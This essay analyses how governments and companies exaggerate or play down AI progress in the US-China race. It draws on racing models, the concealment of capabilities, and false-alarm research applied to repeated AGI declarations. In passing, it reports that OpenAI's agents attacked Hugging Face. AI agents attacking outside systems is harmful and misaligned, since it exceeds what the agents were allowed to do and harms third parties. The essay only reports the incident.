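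Some evidence supports the other side. In November 2026 the commission's *All Announcements* (2026) page reported that China had proposed restricting exports of its frontier AI models. China presumably considers these models strategic assets, but it might value them for commerce or ordinary military use, so the proposal is better evidence of rivalry than of a race to AGI.

In a joint report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) credited Chinese models with "near-frontier performance" but added that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, high scores could make China look more capable of independent research than it is. Developers can stay close behind a rival by learning from its models, but they need other methods to overtake it.

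The extraction finding makes Chinese developers look less impressive, so the report didn't simply talk China up. But each part of its assessment supports one of its recommendations. Near-frontier performance is a reason to build an American alternative to Chinese open models, and extraction is a reason to punish the companies responsible.

People who think the race is real have a stronger argument than any of this evidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced American policymakers, argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could still compete to build it. If he is right about the advantage, even a small chance that China gets there first matters a great deal. On this view, the United States shouldn't wait for proof that China is racing, because proof might come too late.

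Critics reply that acting on this fear could start the race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way, by encouraging people to cut corners on safety and making cooperation harder. Abiri cites several works as challenges to the arms-race story, including Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025).

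The disagreement is partly about payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the race as its supporters see it. Two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so in this game, exaggerating the chance that China is racing would not change its rival's best choice.

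Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for the winner. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this risk reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. A country should now do whatever its rival does. If it is unsure what that is, it should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 50 per cent. An official who exaggerated that chance, putting it at 60 per cent instead of 40, would reverse the decision. The exaggeration could also be self-fulfilling, because the rival might see the country racing and start racing too.

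### The same claim, for opposite policies

Some of the claims that governments repeat about China come from companies. Companies that want very different things benefit from saying that China is close, as three statements from early 2025 show.

OpenAI has used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation. In March 2025 it warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, it has also argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race. Such rules would also have hurt OpenAI, which trains its models on copyrighted material.

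In January 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the prospect of transformative AI to support tighter export controls on chips. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, so it would lose little from stricter controls and might gain from them.

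Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, has argued for looser US export controls. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

All three may have believed what they said. But how close China is doesn't settle any of these questions alone. Opponents of regulation also have to believe that rules would slow American companies enough to matter. Supporters of tighter controls assume that China can't easily do without American chips, while supporters of looser ones assume that it soon will be able to. Officials can learn more by examining these assumptions than by arguing about how close China is.

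Readers could also ask what the speaker would recommend if China were far behind. A supporter of export controls can cite a large gap as evidence that the controls are working, and a small one as evidence that they need tightening. The USCC has used both kinds of argument. In 2025 it complained of China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of the controls, and in 2026 it credited them with preserving the gap in computing power. Both findings may be accurate, and the controls may be good policy, but readers can't tell from the commission's support for controls alone how close China is.

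Politicians have used the claim much as OpenAI has. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to strengthen their militaries. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters of the ban said that without it the country would lose the race to China. In July the Trump administration published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

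The administration already believed what OpenAI and Google told it in their proposals for the plan. The companies submitted the proposals in March, a month after Vance's speech and almost two months after President Trump had ordered action to enhance American leadership in AI, so the dates don't suggest that the government took its position from them. The proposals may still have mattered, because officials could then cite the companies as expert support.

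Companies probably have more influence on what the government believes about facts that only they can see. For instance, if Chinese developers extract capabilities by sending huge numbers of questions to American models, the best evidence is in American companies' usage records. Those companies have a reason to report extraction, since such reports make their Chinese competitors look like imitators and may persuade the government to act against them. The government could check a report by examining the records itself, much as it used satellites to check the Air Force's list of missile sites.

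Abiri objects to the argument that countries must give up regulation to stay ahead. If the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in about a year, he argues, any lead gained by deregulating will not last. This figure is the strongest support for the claim that China is close, but it also weakens the case for sacrificing safety to stay ahead. A supporter of racing could answer that a lead of a few months is enough if AI soon starts to improve itself, but the figure is not evidence that it will.

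### Can accurate information make a race more dangerous?

Even an accurate estimate of a rival's progress might do harm, not just an exaggerated one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids a catastrophe, which would harm everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

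Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each considers losing to the other as bad as a disaster. If one is ahead by 0.6, it can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win, because its rival can't catch up even by abandoning safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 40 per cent. If its lead is only 0.2, it has to reduce its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

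Exaggerating a rival's progress is therefore dangerous in this model even if the race is real. A team that led by 0.6 but believed it led by 0.2 would double the chance of disaster for no benefit. The Air Force's forecasts would have had this effect if the only way for the government to build missiles faster had been to make them less safe.

But an accurate estimate can also be dangerous if it reveals that the race is close. The next table shows the average chance of disaster when two teams know neither capability, when each knows only its own, and when both know both capabilities. In the first version, losing is as bad as a disaster, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. In the second, losing to a safe rival is half as good as winning safely, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, so cutting safety affects who wins more.

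| What the teams know | Losing is as bad as disaster, capability 0 to 2 | Losing is half as good as winning, capability 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In both versions, the teams are safest when they know nothing, because neither can tell that it is behind and needs to gamble. If each team learns about its rival as well as itself, the risk rises in the first version, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned, but falls in the second, because a team that can see it has a comfortable lead no longer has to cut safety just in case.

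Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualify the warning in their work on information and risk in international technology races. As the table shows, whether governments should withhold information from each other depends on how badly they want to beat each other, how much safety slows them down and how close they turn out to be in the race.

The model also leaves out things that matter for the United States and China. Its teams can't lie, negotiate, inspect each other or decide not to race, and their capabilities don't depend on how much they invest. In the missile gap, ignorance didn't make the United States cautious, because Khrushchev's boasts and the Air Force's forecasts took the place of evidence. A government that knows nothing about its rival's AI will probably also hear from people who claim to know, and many of them will want something from the government.

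## Why governments play progress down

Governments can also gain by making AI seem less advanced, or less dangerous, than it is. The two are separate, since someone can think that AGI will arrive next year and be harmless, or that it is decades away and will be catastrophic. The table lists the usual motives for playing AI down and shows which impression would serve each.

| Motive | Denying that AGI is near | Denying that AGI is dangerous |
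|---|---|---|
| Hiding a lead | Helps | Makes little difference |
| Not provoking a rival | Helps | May help |
| Calming voters | Helps, especially about jobs | Helps |
| Resisting demands for regulation | Helps | Helps |
| Preventing a fall in share prices | Backfires | Helps |

Concern about share prices gives governments a reason to play down AI's dangers but not its progress, because investors are paying for future models. American stocks slipped on 14 September 2026 after several AI executives called for slower development, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), since a slowdown could reduce demand for chips and data centres. A government worried about the markets therefore had reason to dismiss the dangers behind those calls. Telling investors that AGI was remote would probably have lowered prices further.

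### When to show a secret capability

Military planners have long had to choose between hiding an advantage and displaying it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, winter 2019–20) studies capabilities that work only while they are secret, such as a way of tracking enemy submarines. If a state reveals one, its rivals may become more cautious, but they may also find a countermeasure. A concealed capability will still work in a war, but it brings the state no influence in peacetime because nobody else knows about it.

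*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the problem. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet announced it, so the machine deters nobody.

Earlier scholars mostly stressed the reasons for secrecy. Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could build a substitute, and if the rival might not be able to counter it. Suppose a secret weapon would be worth 10 to a state in a war, and showing it would bring 3 in influence now. If the rival would then have an even chance of finding a defence, and the state has no substitute, the state expects to lose 5, more than it gains, and should keep the weapon secret. If it could build a substitute 60 per cent as useful, its expected loss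 falls to 2 and it should show the weapon. The expected loss is also 2 if there is no substitute but the rival has only a one in five chance of finding a defence.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that the argument covers software as well as weapons and sensors. A hacking tool that exploits a single unknown flaw is useless once the rival repairs the flaw, so its owner should hide the tool. An AI model that is good at finding flaws is safer to show, because it can look for another flaw when the rival repairs one. A government with such a model might therefore do best to advertise the model but keep secret the flaws it has found.

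AI models are also easier to copy than submarines. A spy who stole the file containing a model's parameters would have the whole model, and displaying what it can do gives rivals more reason to steal it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) is a published debate about this problem of technology spreading, with Green and Long among the participants.

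Access to chips affects how well a rival can respond. If China learned that an American model was far ahead, American export controls would make it harder for China to catch up. If the United States learned that a Chinese model was far ahead, it could tighten the controls. Green and Long's reasoning therefore implies that American leaders are likely to boast more about AI than Chinese leaders, whatever either country has built.

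Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal something so that its competitors spend money on defences against a capability they only partly understand. A government could likewise use an impressive AI demonstration to push a rival into an expensive response.

The theory fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the state controls the capability. Companies built the most advanced American models, and they decide what to announce about them. A government that wanted to hide a lead would need their cooperation, but some of these companies are trying to sell shares, which gives them a reason to publicize their progress.

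### How secrecy about fission gave itself away

Researchers can reveal a secret by stopping publication of their work. After scientists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, the physicist Leo Szilard worried that this process, called fission, might lead to a bomb, and he urged colleagues not to publish. *Scientists with a secret*, in Physics Today, recounts this attempt. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, among others, but Joliot's group still published its results in *Nature* in 1939.

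American physicists voluntarily agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. Papers describing the discovery of plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb, reached the journal *Physical Review* in 1941 but did not appear until 1946. By then, the US Army wanted to relax the wartime restrictions and release whatever it safely could (APS News, 2024).

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause, was a lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb.

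How much he should have inferred from the missing articles depends on how likely they were to disappear for other reasons. Suppose he began by thinking there was a 20 per cent chance of a Western weapons programme, and a 90 per cent chance that such a programme would make the articles disappear. If there was only a 10 per cent chance that they would have disappeared without a programme, their absence should have raised his estimate to 69 per cent. If that chance was 50 per cent, his estimate should have risen only to 31 per cent.

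There were other possible explanations. Many physicists had left their usual research for war work such as radar. American scientists had also not responded to Flyorov's own discovery, which Soviet observers reportedly took as another clue. But JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler was also a good reason not to reply to a Soviet paper.

It is easy to overrate the role of Flyorov's letter in bringing about the Soviet bomb. In February 1941, the physicist Viktor Maslov had already urged the defence commissar to pursue military uses of atomic energy (Maslov, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Soviet spies had also reported on British atomic research that autumn. The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed what he had guessed.

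Western secrecy partly worked. Flyorov could infer that a programme existed, but not how to make plutonium or design a bomb. To hide the programme itself, Western governments would have needed physicists to keep publishing harmless papers on fission at close to the old rate.

Silence about AI research is informative only when it departs from past practice. Frontier developers in the United States already publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from one more unpublished method. It would mean more if a group that regularly released its models and papers stopped, or if several leading researchers on one subject stopped publishing at the same time. Even then, the group might have nothing worth publishing, or the researchers might have joined a secretive start-up.

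### What American officials have denied

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, posted on X on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier. He meant predictions that one model would reach AGI, use its intelligence to improve itself and quickly leave the others behind. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasons for thinking this had not happened: the leading models had similar benchmark scores, their makers kept overtaking one another, and the models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics.

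His evidence supports a narrower conclusion than his opening line. Companies kept overtaking one another, so none had a runaway lead by August 2025. But the *AI 2027* scenario put superintelligence at the end of 2027, so the absence of a take-off two years earlier couldn't refute it. Close competition also doesn't mean slow progress, since five companies can all advance quickly at once.

Sacks was disputing a particular path to AGI, and with it the fear that a single company would end up with all the power. He didn't claim that progress was slow. He wrote that "None of this is to gainsay the progress", and that the situation could change. But the argument suited his politics. Fortune (2025) says he used it to reassure people about AI's economic effects, and according to Fortune (2026), he warned in January 2026 that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race.

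By September 2026 Sacks was co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development, he told them to "go ahead". He said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but admitted, "I don't see what you see in the lab", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also suspected they wanted to slow down partly because they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

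If Sacks hadn't seen the developers' most advanced models, he wasn't hiding what they could do. In that case, his reassurances also deserved less weight than his position suggested, because he had much the same evidence as any well-informed outsider.

President Trump went further than Sacks. The weekend that Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were behind them. On Monday 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Trump also compared the safety concerns to hoaxes and said that regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

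Eight days later, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence". On 29 September he and executives from six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. Someone who opposes regulation can still accept voluntary checks, but would have less reason to if they thought the dangers were a hoax.

Trump called existing AI products "superintelligence", a word that usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. If anything, the new name overstates progress by making transformative AI sound closer than it is. Trump also said repeatedly that "whoever wins AI, wins", which would make little sense if he thought AI would stay a modest tool.

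After his September summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he also openly put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He refused to share the technology behind it, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is close to what a country should do under Green and Long's theory when its rival can't easily respond.

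There is a stronger case that Trump understated the risk. He dismissed safety fears two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, his own administration had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models. In the same post that rejected guardrails, he said the government had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which, if true, means the fears had some basis. His government then negotiated a channel with China for reporting AI incidents.

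Trump had several motives. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and AP reports that many voters opposed new data centres and feared losing their jobs to AI. In a March Gallup poll, nearly half of respondents strongly opposed building AI data centres in their area. But the election can't be the whole explanation, because Trump had resisted AI regulation since returning to office in 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's AI order. He may also have believed that existing powers were enough. He wrote that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, claiming that the danger was under control rather than imaginary.

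By November his tone was milder. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials who justify their policies by the race with China can't easily go much further in denying progress, because that justification depends on the technology working.

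### Two names for one dialogue

The American and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the September summit. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American account, and *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains the Chinese one.

| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
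| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Agreement on terminology | Both leaders will use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two governments therefore agreed on almost everything except the subject of their talks. Both accounts are also vague about the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

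Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term and that countries could "seek consensus" as the technology developed. This politely implied that there was no consensus yet. When the two presidents met again on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still using "SI" and Xinhua was still using "AI", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

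Beijing may have avoided "super intelligence" because the term implies that a decisive technology has arrived, which could alarm people at home or make competition with America more tense. But the reason may be more mundane. Trump complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, which doesn't translate well because the Chinese term, 人工智能, literally describes intelligence made by people. Chinese diplomats might also have refused to adopt Washington's vocabulary, whatever they thought about AI.

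The governments' accounts of their meetings had differed before. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that both sides claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". The difference over AI's name in September is therefore weak evidence of China's beliefs about when superintelligence will arrive.

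### Why China emphasises applications

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The guidelines set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, which don't depend on anyone building AGI.

The simplest reading is that applications really are the priority. Local officials and companies act on targets like these, so setting them only to hide another priority would misdirect a lot of effort. This reading also fits the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2026 account of China's strategy, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a race to AGI.

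A government can favour applications and still want to lead in frontier AI. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, have publicly named AGI as a goal. Outsiders who read only the AI Plus targets would underestimate what Chinese companies are attempting, even though nobody had misled them.

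A second possible reason is caution. If China's leaders fear losing control of AI, they might well prefer to discuss its use in factories and hospitals. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, and in Shenzhen he proposed that China and the United States work together to ensure that it does. According to Bessent, Xi and Trump agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though neither government put this in a written statement. A Fudan University commentary (2026) welcomed the May summit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

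China's armed forces seem less cautious. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that they have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. Liao supports the two presidents' understanding but wants clear rules on which decisions people must make, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Chinese leaders might stress human control mainly to reassure other countries.

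The remaining possibility is that China is concealing its progress. Schneider's argument about Huawei applies to AI models as well, since American officials would probably restrict China's access to chips further if they thought it was close to AGI. China has also proposed limiting exports of its frontier models, which suggests that it values them more than its talk of everyday applications implies.

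The evidence for concealment is thin, though. Outsiders can test the many open models that Chinese developers release, and some of those developers talk openly about AGI. A secret frontier project would also need many chips. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites. China could spread the work over several sites, but training one model across distant sites is harder.

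A motive to conceal progress doesn't show that China is concealing any, since it would want to avoid tighter chip controls whether it was secretly racing to AGI or only trying to automate its factories. Outsiders could learn more by watching whether Chinese developers keep publishing. If a developer that had released its best models for years suddenly stopped, it might be hiding a breakthrough, but the new export limits, a chip shortage or a decision to start charging customers could also explain the change.

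## What repeated AGI announcements do to attention and trust

Between January 2025 and September 2026, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI each said that AGI had arrived or was very close. Their companies all stood to gain if people believed them. Listeners who learn to dismiss such announcements might also dismiss a true one or ignore an important warning. People respond less strongly to an alarm after many false ones, an effect that researchers who study hospital monitors call alarm fatigue.

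### Who declared AGI, and what they meant

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Definition given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Son | "AGI is coming very, very soon" | None |
| Late 2025 | Altman | AGI "kinda went whooshing by" | None |
| Early 2026 | Altman | "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | None |
| March 2026 | Huang | "I think we've achieved AGI" | An AI that can build a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one |
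| 1 September 2026 | Altman | AGI is "sort of" here, or "close, at least" | None |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Left to the reader |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang | "AGI has arrived" | None |

Son was speaking at the launch of the Stargate data-centre project, moments after promising to start spending $100 billion immediately. The official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), shows that he began the sentence with "I think". Hanna and Bender omit this when they quote him, which makes an opinion sound like a statement of fact.

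Altman has changed his position on AGI several times. In December 2024 he said AGI would come soon but wouldn't be a huge deal, after years of saying it would reshape society, according to TechYes' *AGI is coming and nobody cares* (2024), a copy of an item from The Verge. A month later he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025) treats his change of tone as part of a wider trend.

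The remark about AGI "whooshing by" is hard to trace. An NDTV opinion column quotes it, along with "Okay, fine, we built AGIs", but doesn't name an interview. It may come from *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025), published that December. Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* includes nine quotations from that conversation, among them Altman's complaint that AGI is "very under-defined", but not this remark, so its wording is less certain than the rest of the table.

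Altman then told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. A few days later he said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

Huang's March claim used a definition from his interviewer, Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asks how long it will be until an AI can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answers, "I think it's now." He explains that Fridman "didn't say forever", so an app that a few billion people briefly paid 50 cents to use would count. He puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman had proposed the test. By September, Roytburg (2026) was attributing the definition to Huang in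 *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

Altman dismissed the term "AGI" again just before OpenAI celebrated it. In an interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and said that declaring it would have no significance, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. The next day, he promoted much more capable models and told Axios to "take our word for it" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

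On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman told reporters that people might look back on AGI's creation and decide that "it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier in the year he had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he now said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves.

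When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra made no formal claim to AGI. They also left out Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the closest it has to a test of its charter's definition of AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes the omission but accepts that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI and that the missing score doesn't disprove it.

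Three days later Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X, praised the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra and looked forward to 400,000 more. Brockman shared the post and dated the start of the AGI era to "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today. That claim is hard to contradict with evidence because it covers three models, one of which doesn't exist yet.

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up a list of ten tests that includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. By Marcus's count, Astra passes one or two. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca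 Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to support a verdict.

TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* called Huang "The CEO who cried AGI?" and noted that he too had recently described the term as effectively meaningless. But most of these statements, apart from Huang's last post, came with a qualification. Headlines dropped many of these qualifications, so the public probably remembers more false alarms than the speakers think they raised.

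### How people remember GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but released only a much smaller version. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The same day, The Guardian ran a headline saying the model "may be too dangerous to release".

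OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. Two young researchers published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and OpenAI released the original that November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Verge announced the release under the headline "OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share", which presented an uncertain precaution from nine months earlier as a confident claim that had failed.

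OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may not have been a false alarm. The company was warning about misuse, not announcing AGI, and it can be reasonable to take precautions against something that probably won't happen. Warnings that prevent harm also often look mistaken, because the harm never happens. The delay in releasing GPT-2 may have helped prevent misuse by giving people time to prepare, though the copy published in August makes that less likely.

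### What research on false alarms has found

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with a shock again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. A false alarm can therefore reduce fear of the next threat, but people who feel less afraid may still protect themselves.

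In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked at deaths and injuries instead. They compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. They had no record of how individuals responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways they did not account for.

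In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting on nights when the roads didn't freeze. Volunteers made worse decisions when these false alarms were very common and also when they were very rare. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling volunteers the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

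Other research has found that false alarms have little or no effect. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents after South Carolina ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in 1996 that struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary orders had little influence on whether residents expected to evacuate in future. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-east of the country and found that a county's false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people said they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter.

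*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they couldn't tell that their county had more of them. People also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm.

Alarm fatigue seems clearer in hospitals, where alarms are far more frequent. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied video of nurses in a children's hospital and found that 87 per cent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours. They may have been busier at those times, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the monitors less.

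The effect of false alarms therefore seems real in some settings but much weaker than in the fable, where the villagers stop coming altogether. Seven AGI declarations in twenty months could damage the speakers' credibility, but they are unlikely to wear listeners out the way hundreds of hospital alarms a day can.

### How much trust a false alarm should cost

A listener can rationally lose some trust in a source. Suppose an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, and a source detects it 90 per cent of the time. The listener thinks the source is equally likely to be careful or eager. A careful source raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without an event, and an eager one does so in 80 per cent of them.

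The event happens in 50 of every 1,000 years, and the source raises an alarm in 45 of those. It also raises an alarm in 45 per cent of the other 950 years on average, which adds about 428 false alarms. The first alarm should therefore raise the listener's estimate of the chance of the event from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent (45 out of 473).

If that alarm proves false, the listener's estimate of the chance that the source is careful falls from one in two to one in nine, because an eager source was eight times as likely as a careful one to raise it. The next alarm then raises the listener's belief to only 6.2 per cent.

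| What the listener knows about the source | Chance that it is careful | Belief in the event after a new alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 9.5% |
| One false alarm | 11% | 6.2% |
| Two false alarms | 2% | 5.7% |
| One false alarm, then two quiet years without the event | 72% | 13.7% |
| It is certainly careful | 100% | 32% |

The first false alarm causes most of the loss of trust, because the listener has little left to lose by the second. Whether this matters depends on the listener's decision. If protection costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $15 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the event is above 6.7 per cent. The listener should then buy it at the first alarm, but not at the second if the first was false. If the loss were $100 million, protection would be worth buying at any chance above 1 per cent, and the source's record wouldn't affect the decision.

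Trust can recover after a false alarm about AGI. A source eager to announce AGI rarely stays quiet about it for two years, so two years of silence are good evidence that a source is careful, and they more than make up for one false alarm. A company that talks about AGI whenever it releases a model never gives listeners this evidence.

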